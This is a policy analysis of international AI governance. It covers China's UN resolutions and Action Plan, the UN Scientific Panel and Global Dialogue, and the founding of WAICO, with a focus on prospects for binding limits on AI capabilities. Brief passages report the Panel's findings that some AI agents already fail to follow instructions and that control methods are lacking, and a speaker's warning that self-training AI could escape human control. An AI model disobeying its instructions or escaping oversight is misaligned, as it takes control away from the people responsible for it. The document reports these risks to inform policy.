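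China Daily gave prominence to the call for a non-discriminatory business environment, which readers in Beijing would connect with the US chip controls. The earlier American text used the same words and applied them to companies, governments and scholars together. Another delegation may have asked for them during the negotiations, but the United States accepted them twice in four months and kept its export controls, so they do not seem to restrain anyone.

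### The action plan, the group of friends and the Global Digital Compact

China soon followed the resolution with an AI capacity-building action plan. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it in September 2024, at a meeting that China and Zambia co-hosted during the Assembly's leaders' week (UN Web TV recording, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*). He promised ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In December the two governments launched a "group of friends" on the subject, the UN's term for an informal caucus of states with a shared interest. The group has no legal powers. Zambia had also sponsored the American draft in March, so its involvement did not mean it was siding with China against the United States.

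The plan and the group won support from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a political and security grouping of Eurasian states that includes China and Russia. Its leaders met in Tianjin on 1 September 2025 and issued a separate declaration on AI. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the leaders support the UN's "central role" in AI decision-making, ask for respect for national sovereignty and want a balance between development and security. They set no limits on AI. The list of nine governments that made the declaration does not include India, which is also a member.

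In their general declaration the same day, the SCO leaders asserted that all countries enjoy "the equal right to develop and use AI", citing resolution 78/311. The resolution refers only to equal opportunities, which is a weaker claim because a government can offer everyone the same opportunity within common limits. Fourteen months after the resolution was adopted by consensus, China and its partners were thus using it as authority for a principle they had not got into the text.

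The new UN bodies, by contrast, began as proposals from an expert advisory group appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. The group recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. World leaders included both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of pledges on technology that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

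### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

Spain and Costa Rica led another eleven months of talks to settle the details. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Spain's Foreign Ministry took the consensus as a sign of broad international support (*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). China had supported the creation of both bodies a month earlier, in the Action Plan.

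Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. Each year they summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, follows a similar rule. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and the AI resolution contains no such step, so diplomats have less chance to weaken the findings.

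The Panel may therefore report that nobody can reliably control a certain kind of system, but it may not recommend that governments ban such systems. The Panel has no laboratory and no right to see a company's unreleased models. If developers don't publish what their systems can do, it has little to summarise.

The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies, scholars and civil society take part. Its subjects include safe AI, capacity gaps, human rights, "robust human oversight" and open AI models. Participants discuss these subjects but take no decisions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary in their own names.

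The one opening for an agreed text is the consultations between governments that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Compact. A government could propose capability limits as a priority area, but a common understanding falls far short of a treaty. At the same review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

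Neither body may deal with military AI, and successive drafts widened this exclusion. In the UN's second revised draft (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the pledges in the Compact. The third draft applied it to the new resolution, in almost the same words as China's resolution of 2024. The fourth draft, in July, extended the exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted it in that form. The drafts don't show which delegations wanted the change.

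The exclusion of military uses seriously hinders anyone who wants a limit on capabilities. A model that can break into a well-defended network is equally useful to a criminal gang and an army. The Panel can study only the gang's use of it, even though the army's interest is the main reason a government might refuse to give the model up.

### The American objection

The consensus lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the 40 members Guterres had recommended, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

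According to the UN's press release on the meeting, the American delegate strongly objected to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind". She called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and asked the organisation to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) identified her as Lauren Lovelace and reported her saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority over it to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent. At the Security Council that September, an American representative again rejected global governance of AI, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

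The objection is weak as a description of this Panel, which can hardly dictate when it may not prescribe anything. Guterres said that three UN offices had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Panel has two American and two Chinese members. Lovelace had a stronger point about what might come later. The United States leads in AI and would lose the most from a ceiling on it, yet it has one vote in an Assembly where developing countries hold the majority. China's diplomats have the opposite worry, about small groups of Western countries. So far, though, the US government is the one that has invoked sovereignty against UN work on AI.

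Developing countries mostly regretted the vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, repeated the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give poorer countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Mexico praised the mix of countries at different technological levels. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Panel's Russian member, whom it accused of close ties to state institutions.

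China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The UN's summary of his remarks includes nothing on dangerous capabilities. The request is legitimate, and the resolution gives the Panel opportunities as well as risks to study. But the Panel's 40 part-time experts have limited time each year, and work on training needs would leave them less time to study loss of control.

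### The first report and the first Dialogue

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with a strong emphasis on safety. Its members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not, as dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported. They also concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, added that science could not rule out catastrophic harm as capabilities grow, whether from the systems alone or from malicious users.

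Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported Bengio's warning in full to Chinese state media's English readers. It also described the dilemma that the Panel put to governments, which need evidence to regulate AI but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. This is close to an argument for setting limits before there is proof, but the Panel could not draw that conclusion itself. It did find that "stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards are needed", as quoted in Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, and this finding already tests how much its "non-prescriptive" mandate permits.

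Other findings gave developing countries reasons to care about more than access. Many of them depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or adapt", according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. This matters for capability limits because a country that cannot test a model has to take somebody else's word that it falls below an agreed threshold. If China's training programmes taught officials to evaluate models as well as use them, more countries could check whether others were complying with a limit. Resolution 78/311 would allow such training but does not include it in its list of activities.

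El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. Guterres asked for wider access to AI and said at the opening ceremony that any future agreement must put safety first, above all the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke that day on "Bridging AI Divides". Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to start from inclusiveness, keep the UN as the main channel and concentrate on capacity-building. The word *anquan* appears once in the Chinese version, in a list of adjectives for the digital future, and the English version translates it as "secure". Jia did not mention the findings that the Panel had published five days earlier. His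 session was about access to AI, so this is only slight evidence of what China thinks about the risks.

Jia described digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products independently, without being forced to take sides. That is narrower than the right to one's own path of AI development in the foreign ministry's position paper later that month, and a limit on AI capabilities would barely restrict it. Similarly, countries can choose freely among aircraft makers even though none of the makers may sell an aircraft that has failed its safety tests.

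### Can a forum of 193 states produce a limit?

Supporters of UN centrality can make a good case that limits on AI capabilities need the UN. A ban on a dangerous capability fails if developers can move to a country that has not joined. Governments are also more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write, but in 2024 the UN's advisory group found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the seven non-UN international initiatives on AI governance that it examined. A ban drawn up by the United States, Britain and a few allies would look to these governments much like the chip controls, whereas negotiating and ratifying one themselves would be an exercise of their sovereignty, in the sense of the *Wimbledon* judgment.

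Critics answer that a forum of this kind will never agree on a limit, and the record since 2024 partly supports them. China won consensus for its resolution with a text that omits sovereignty and equal rights and, apart from algorithmic bias, is vague about the dangers of AI. The consensus of 2025 produced two bodies that may not prescribe policy, make decisions or discuss military AI. Delegations seem to have reached agreement by removing whatever a powerful state disliked, and several powerful states would strongly dislike a binding limit on AI capabilities. The annual schedule makes this worse. According to Engadget, the Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, so it may double several times between one Dialogue and the next.

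A sceptic could add that the UN suits a government that wants credit for supporting limits without risking having to accept any. China's requests in New York and Geneva were overwhelmingly about capacity-building, which fits that suspicion but also the simpler explanation that most General Assembly members ask for capacity-building. The United States has also done more than China to keep the UN away from AI.

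The General Assembly prefers to adopt texts by consensus but does not require it. Any member can call a vote, and a majority then carries the text. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in a Geneva forum that does require consensus, so Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because certain named states must ratify it first, and some of them, including China and the United States, have not. One objector therefore cannot stop the Assembly from adopting a limit on AI, but it can refuse to join, and the limit will not achieve much if that objector is an AI power.

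Russia put forward a draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions for the Assembly. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. On 24 November 2026 the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with China, India and Brazil in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. The majority did not settle the matter, since the draft still had to go before the full Assembly in December.

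The two sides explained the split differently. A Russian diplomat told journalists that Western governments could not accept passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies, CNews reported. EconoTimes reported that the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, the European Union accused Russia of trying to prejudge the review of the Compact, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Many of the governments behind the 57 votes had voted for the Panel's members in February, so the votes were not a rejection of UN work on AI as such. Still, most rich countries did not support a text that affirmed a central role for the UN in discussing AI and imposed no limits on anyone.

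According to the Panel's report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The two governments could therefore limit nearly all of today's most capable systems without the agreement of the other 191 UN member states. They would need the others later, as chips got cheaper and models spread. This suggests that the UN is better placed to extend a limit than to start one. Jia's phrase "main channel" allows for this sequence, and in practice China does not treat the UN as the only route, since it founded WAICO outside the UN system.

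The UN Security Council can bind every member state. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and China voted for the order. The Council could do the same for dangerous AI capabilities, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. That would depend mainly on agreement between the United States and China, which the Council could then quickly extend to every member state.

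Even a body without powers can help governments prepare for binding rules. The climate panel's reports are non-prescriptive too, and governments adopted a binding framework convention within two years of its first report in 1990, although the convention included no binding caps on emissions. The AI Panel will publish a fuller report in 2027. If it describes specific capabilities and the evidence that they are dangerous, negotiators will be able to start their work on thresholds from a text that neither China nor the United States wrote.

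Whether all countries can take part in the process will depend partly on money. Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel and the Dialogue no new budget and relies on voluntary donations to bring delegates from poorer countries. Zambia, China's partner in the group of friends, abstained on the Russian draft in November because nobody had secured the funds for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the 2027 Dialogue. The consultations on common understandings are due to take place there.

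## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

China published the Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, its main annual AI event, where Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO the same day. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) noted that the plan came out while diplomats in New York were still negotiating what the UN's new Panel and Dialogue would do.

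Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its international chapter calls for selling American AI to allies, enforcing the chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. According to the law firm Willkie, those bodies include the UN, the OECD and the G7 (China belongs only to the UN), and the plan offers American technology to countries willing to join an "AI alliance".

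The American and Chinese plans may have come out so close together by coincidence. Trump had ordered the American plan in January with a 180-day deadline, which ran out on 22 July, and the Shanghai conference usually meets in July. However, Graham Brookie, one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, thought the timing was no coincidence.

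The contrast with the American plan suited Beijing. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* observes that the Chinese plan does not mention the United States or any other country, whereas American officials wrote openly of China as an adversary. Yet the American plan is more specific about dangerous AI. It has headings on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models (the most capable ones), on biosecurity, and on research into interpreting and controlling AI, while the Chinese plan names no dangerous capabilities. Neither government proposed an international rule on such capabilities, and Just Security found no credible mechanism in either plan for bridging their differences.

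### A conference document without signatories

The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), lists the conference as its publisher. It has a preamble with six principles, followed by thirteen numbered points, and no list of signatories. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, notes that the central government did not issue the plan directly and had not publicly identified anyone to carry it out.

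Chinese officials and scholars describe the plan as a more collective effort. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, thanked "all countries" for contributing to its "adoption". Liang (2025), a Tsinghua University professor, wrote in the Xinhua column *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* that China released it jointly with international partners. A similar description also reached Kenya, where Biegon (2025), in *Toward a Shared Future*, told the national broadcaster's audience that the plan was "led by China" and supported by extensive international participation.

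Neither Ma nor Liang named a partner. China hosted a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations at the conference, but Concordia AI reports that the meeting had no immediate outputs. Other governments may well have commented on drafts, but nobody can hold them to a text that doesn't carry their names.

Four days after the plan's release, China's ambassador sent it to the UN. His letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025, cited in the UN's Spanish edition), called the plan a follow-up to the Global Digital Compact and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document, which would give it no legal force. His predecessor had made the same request for the Initiative.

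The plan binds no one, including China. It is good evidence of what Beijing wants, because the foreign ministry published it and the ambassador circulated it under his own signature, but it offers little evidence of what any other government has accepted.

### Development, data and standards

Six of the thirteen points are about building and using AI. Points 1 and 2 call for faster digital infrastructure, "bold experimentation" and the removal of technology barriers. Point 3 lists areas where AI should be used, from manufacturing to farming and poverty reduction. Point 4 calls for clean power, networks and data centres, and for help for the Global South in "truly accessing" AI. Point 7 proposes joint standards for AI's energy and water use. Point 9 calls on governments to be early users of AI in hospitals, schools and transport, and to regularly assess the safety of the systems they use there.

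In Point 4, China also proposes a "unified computing power standard system". The proposal concerns infrastructure that works across borders, but it matters for capability limits too, probably by accident. A treaty that capped the computation used to train a model would need an agreed way to measure that computation, and negotiators would have less to settle if engineers had already agreed on one for commercial reasons.

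In points 5 and 6, China calls for cross-border open-source software communities, shared technical documentation, and a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data". But Iria Puyosa, another of the Atlantic Council experts, says that Chinese calls for secure data flows often indicate a wish to keep data under state control. She thinks this may appeal to some African and BRICS governments, while digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America fear the surveillance that state control allows.

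Point 8 covers technical standards and three organisations that write them: the International Telecommunication Union, which is a UN agency, and ISO and IEC, which are federations of national standards bodies. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, notes that China already has national committees that mirror the ISO and IEC committees on AI and cybersecurity. Such standards could establish how to test a model for a dangerous ability. But they are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, and they seldom ban a product altogether.

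The United States also plans to use its influence in these bodies. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes an instruction to federal agencies to "leverage the U.S. position" in diplomatic and standard-setting forums. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would have to come from committees where China and the United States are each trying to contain the other's influence.

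### Point 10, sentence by sentence

One of the plan's thirteen points is devoted to safety. It is the longest in the English version, at about 155 words, and all six of its sentences begin "We need to".

| What point 10 asks for | Verbs | Who would have to act | Threshold or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely risk assessment, countermeasures and a "widely recognized safety governance framework" | conduct, propose, establish | Governments, presumably | No level of risk, no deadline |
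| Management of AI by category and tier; risk testing; shared information and emergency response | explore, build, promote | Governments and testing bodies | Tiers, but none at which AI is forbidden; no duty to report |
| Better protection of data, including training data | improve, strengthen | Regulators and developers | Standards without stated content |
| More research, secure development standards, more interpretable and transparent AI | increase, implement, enhance | Governments and developers | No sum of money; developers would have a duty only if a state made the standards law |
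| Traceability of AI services, to prevent misuse | explore | Service providers | None |
| Open platforms for best practice, and international cooperation | advocate, promote | Anyone | None |

The Chinese sentences have no grammatical subject. This is normal in Chinese official prose, where the reader infers the actor, and the translator added "we" to the English. Neither version specifies whether the duty to test falls on OpenAI, the US government or a UN body.

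The Action Plan also weakens the 2023 Initiative's wording on tiered management of AI, which countries are now asked to "explore" rather than "carry out". The wording on testing is stronger, calling for a system to be built rather than for its establishment to be promoted, but no longer refers to risk levels. Traceability now applies only to AI services rather than to AI technologies in general, so a rule based on the new wording could miss a model that a laboratory trains and keeps for its own use.

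It is also unclear who would host the safety framework. In the capacity-building plan that Wang Yi presented in September 2024, China supported a globally interoperable system for assessing AI risks "under the UN framework" (a literal translation). Point 10 of the Action Plan omits the reference to the UN, perhaps because point 11 covers the UN separately. In the Chinese text, the framework should have "broad consensus" behind it, which sounds more like a condition than "widely recognized" in the official English translation.

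Two speakers at the same conference warned of specific dangers that point 10 does not mention. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state-affiliated research academy, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Concordia AI reported both speeches. Point 10 refers only to "risks", "threats", "misuse" and "abuse".

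### What disappeared after 2023

| Matter | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers must respect it abroad | One of six principles, and a basis for global digital governance |
| Equality | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" | "Fairness and inclusiveness" |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability" |
| Military AI | Prudence, above all from major countries | Nothing |
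| Exclusive groups, coercive measures | Opposed | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| New institution | Discuss one to govern AI, within the UN framework | Support for the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Making decisions | By consensus, gradually | No rule |
| Open source | No exception | Open flow of "non-sensitive" technology |
| Safety tests | A system based on risk levels | A system of risk tests, and mutual recognition of assessments |

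These gaps also appear in the Chinese text, so they did not come from translation, unlike the one involving "maliciously" in the Initiative. In November 2025, China (2025) sent the Chinese versions of both documents to a UN commission on science and technology. The Chinese version of the Action Plan also lacks the words for "equal", "human control", "military" and "exclusive groups", and it does not call for a new institution to govern AI.

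"Controllability" is a weak substitute for human control. The Chinese term, *kekong*, does not specify who has control, and Chinese officials have long paired it with *anquan* to describe technology that foreign suppliers cannot tamper with or cut off. A model could be controllable in that sense and still do things its developers never intended.

The omissions do not mean that China had changed its policy. Most of the same points were already missing from the declaration of the 2024 Shanghai conference, which is included in the same submission. That text has nothing on military AI or exclusive groups and replaces human control with "human decision-making and supervision". Conference documents are evidently milder than China's own statements because foreign guests have to be comfortable with them. Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that humanity should always control AI, a principle that the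 plan omits. China also reaffirmed the Initiative by sending it to the UN again four months later.

The omission of "equal rights" from the July 2025 plan is the odd case, because the 2024 declaration still had the phrase. The idea returned that September, when the SCO's leaders asserted an "equal right" to develop AI. Perhaps someone in Shanghai objected to the phrase, but the drafting history is not public.

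The Action Plan's text contains fewer obstacles to capability limits than the Initiative's, because it includes neither an equal right to develop AI nor a rule of consensus. But it also omits the Initiative's clause on human control, which came closest to such a limit. Since China maintains both documents, a negotiator seeking limits would in practice face the Initiative's obstacles as well as the Action Plan's vagueness.

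### Sovereignty as a foundation

The Action Plan makes respect for sovereignty a principle of the governance system, whereas the Initiative treated it mostly as a duty of companies that supply AI abroad. Point 11 calls for a "multilateral global digital governance system" that complies with international law and respects "national sovereignty and developmental differences".

Critics take this as a claim to state control. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council says that China calls state control "sovereignty" and works through the UN to bend international rules toward it. Puyosa agrees about the aim but adds that China and the Group of 77 have argued for years for rules that take account of different stages of development. Many of those governments want a state-centred system for their own reasons, and an American plan for market dominance gives them little reason to prefer a less state-centred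 one.

"Developmental differences" could be a greater obstacle to a capability limit than sovereignty. A state can accept a treaty without losing sovereignty, but respect for differences in development suggests easier terms for developing countries, and China counts itself as one. Easier terms could mean money, training or more time to set up a regulator, none of which would harm a ban. They would defeat the ban if they allowed developing countries to have more capable AI.

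The same point calls the UN "the main channel", a phrase that first appeared in the 2024 declaration. Point 13 covers companies and researchers. Its English title is "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", but the Chinese has only "participation of many parties", not the standard term for "multi-stakeholder" that the Initiative used. The point offers them dialogue, exchange and cooperation, but gives companies no share in decisions. Despite its American-sounding title, it still reflects China's older preference for rules made between states.

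### Three phrases that a limit could use

Mutual recognition means that one country's regulator accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai tests a model's ability to break into computer networks and finds that it falls below an agreed level. A regulator in Brazil could then approve the model based on the Shanghai report. Both countries would have to use the same test and agree on what counts as a pass, so they would already have most of the elements of a capability threshold.

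The proposal appears, oddly, in point 12, on capacity-building, between joint laboratories and training courses in a list of things that "leading countries in AI" might do for developing ones. There it would mainly save poorer countries the cost of testing, but they would have to trust the tester to be honest. A treaty between rivals cannot rest on such trust. The United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for a Chinese model without some way to check it, and China would be unlikely to accept an American certificate for an American model on those terms.

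Recognising each other's tests would also be difficult, because *anquan* assessments may cover far more than dangerous capabilities. ANSI notes that Chinese AI rules prioritise "core socialist values" as well as security. No Western regulator will recognise a test of adherence to those values, so governments would have to agree on a short list of capabilities they all fear and recognise test results only for those.

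The plan's provision on emergency response looks more promising in Chinese than in English. In the official translation, countries are to promote "the sharing of information" and "the development of emergency response". The Chinese text literally calls for building mechanisms to share threat information and handle emergencies, which suggests contact points and procedures that outlast a single crisis. The American plan has a heading on federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, so both governments see the need at home. Incident reports would also help with verification, because a state that must explain why one of its models attacked a foreign hospital network has to reveal something about what the model can do. However, emergency teams act only once a dangerous system has gone wrong, and nobody has a duty to raise the alarm.

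The third phrase is "non-sensitive", in point 5's closing call for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The Chinese text has the same qualification, which the Initiative lacked. By adding it, China accepts that some technology should not circulate freely, and this could include models with dangerous abilities. Point 5 also asks for a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, which could lead to checks before a developer publishes a model's weights.

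The plan does not specify who decides which technologies are sensitive. If each government decides for itself, the term could cover state secrets and commercial advantages as easily as dangerous models. Washington uses the same term. Liang criticizes the American plan for imposing "strong export controls on sensitive technologies", apparently without noticing that the Chinese plan allows for the same category. The two governments may disagree less about whether to withhold technology than about which technology to withhold and from whom.

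### Has development displaced safety?

Several Chinese commentators welcomed the priority the plan gives to development. Liang calls it the "ultimate goal" of AI governance. His list of the plan's original and practical proposals runs from low-power chips to open-source documentation but omits point 10. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), by a researcher at Fudan University, describes a shift from "technology-centric to development-centric" governance and puts alignment with development goals at the centre of the six principles. *From innovation to deployment*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, identifies a doctrine of "deployment as progress", meaning that a country advances more by spreading AI widely than by inventing the best model. The ministerial meeting had a similar emphasis. According to Concordia AI, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and AI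 divides as major challenges, and the official summary did not stress safety.

Concordia AI reads the plan more favourably, as a signal of "strong support for international safety measures" such as joint testing and emergency protocols, though with uncertain effect. It sees a growing view that safety should be part of capacity-building and open-source work. The conference also held its first plenary session on safety that year. Liu also finds practical tools in the text, namely tiered management, as an alternative to one rule for every system, and traceability, which would let regulators supervise AI throughout its life.

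This second reading is right about the tools. Mutual recognition, emergency mechanisms and spending on safety research are new since the Initiative, and officials could start on any of them without a treaty. But the plan lacks a statement of what the tools are meant to prevent. Liang comes close to the problem when he complains that international agreement on AI is "weakly binding". He calls the plan a step from shared values to shared actions, but those actions are still voluntary.

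Later evidence is mixed. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a Fudan report on the year after the plan, finds that security has lost emphasis in national policies worldwide. It attributes this mainly to Western governments, citing the renamed safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The report announces a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security", although that phrase had appeared in the Initiative's introduction in 2023 and the Action Plan left it out. But the report also calls for "clear red lines on security issues", which goes beyond anything in the plan.

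The government's own next step focused on development. On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power and open-source development first. These three areas were already part of the 2025 agenda, and the new plan gives them the backing of government ministries.

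### The plan against the four requirements

The Action Plan contributes more towards a threshold than towards the other three things a binding capability limit needs. A common system of risk tests, with results that several countries recognise, would let negotiators prohibit models with a given capability and know how to apply the prohibition, though they would still have to choose which capability to prohibit.

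The plan creates no legal duty, and the words "explore" and "advocate" are too vague to show that a state has violated them. But the plan does not rule out a treaty. Point 11 lists compliance with international law alongside respect for sovereignty, and a limit on AI in a ratified treaty would be part of international law.

For verification, the plan relies on voluntary disclosure by governments and companies. Shared threat information, traceable services and recognised assessments would help a state show its good faith, but they would do little against a state that was hiding a training run, because the plan would not send foreign inspectors into data centres or require developers to declare what they were building.

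The plan sets no rules that countries could break, so it names no penalties. But point 12 would create joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and infrastructure, which countries would not want to lose. A later treaty could make access to them depend on compliance.

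## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Action Plan named nobody to carry it out. On the day it was published, Li Qiang proposed WAICO, an organisation that could do part of that work. WAICO is now the only one of China's three AI governance projects based on a treaty. States can bind themselves through a treaty, which they could not do through the Initiative or the Action Plan, so it matters what the signatories agreed to and who they are.

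### From Li Qiang's proposal to the signing

Li gave few details in July 2025. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*, China presented the future body as a supplement to the UN, which would remain the main channel, and promised that it would respect sovereignty and equality. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Ma Zhaoxu, the deputy foreign minister, said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

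Xi promoted the proposal himself on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. President Trump was absent, having flown home two days earlier after meeting Xi. The next public step came on 17 June 2026, when the State Council Information Office presented a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, and announced that China was stepping up preparations for WAICO, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). At the same event, the government described WAICO as multilateralism in practice and as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide (CGTN, 2026).

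A month later, on 16 July, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They had needed less than a year, while UN members had spent eleven months settling the working rules of a panel and a dialogue that make no decisions. China could move faster because it chose its partners and apparently did most of the work. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state".

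The day after the signing, China's foreign ministry and its economic planning agency met with the signatories to discuss how to set up WAICO. According to Sina's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), the agenda also included practical cooperation between industries. The planning agency has no role in arms control or diplomacy, so its presence suggests Beijing expects WAICO to produce projects at least as much as rules.

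### What the agreement contains

The account of the articles given here rests on summaries, chiefly the one by Magliveras, and not on the treaty's own text. The main provisions are these:

| Article | Subject | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Human-centred AI for all; an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it; a narrower AI divide; joint action on risks |
| 3 | Functions | Matching supply with demand among members; capacity-building; aligning strategies, governance rules and technical standards; joint research and open source; convergence with UN work; ties to other organisations |
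| 5 and 6 | Organs | A Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| 7 | Voting | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| 9 | Funding | Members' annual contributions, outside gifts, and income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | At least one year's notice |

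WAICO's stated purposes mention risk, but none of its six functions is specifically about it. Nobody is assigned to test models or collect incident reports. A government that wanted WAICO to work on dangerous capabilities could do so only under the heading of governance rules and technical standards, which also covers everything from data formats to the labelling of AI-generated pictures.

Article 3 also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, as the UN's new bodies are restricted, so any limit it adopted would not cover military AI. An international organisation cannot easily get around such a clause. In 1996, for example, the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because the WHO's members had given it authority over health but not over the lawfulness of weapons.

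The summaries differ slightly on sovereignty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the formula of extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits, but does not mention sovereignty. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, adds respect for "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity" and the Charter's principles, which include sovereign equality. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, membership carries no conditions tied to political systems or values.

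None of this would prevent members from voluntarily accepting a limit on AI capabilities. Countries could agree to ban models that can attack power grids whether or not they hold elections. But the emphasis on diversity would help any member that wanted an exception.

The phrase about a "non-discriminatory" environment, which also appears in the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, has even less effect on American chip controls here because the United States has not joined the organization.

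### How the Council decides

The Initiative calls for decisions by consensus. WAICO's members must also try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. China has no veto in the Council, at least according to the summaries, unlike in the UN Security Council. It could therefore be outvoted on AI policy in an organisation it founded and hosts, although this is hard to imagine in practice, since most members hope for Chinese training, models and investment.

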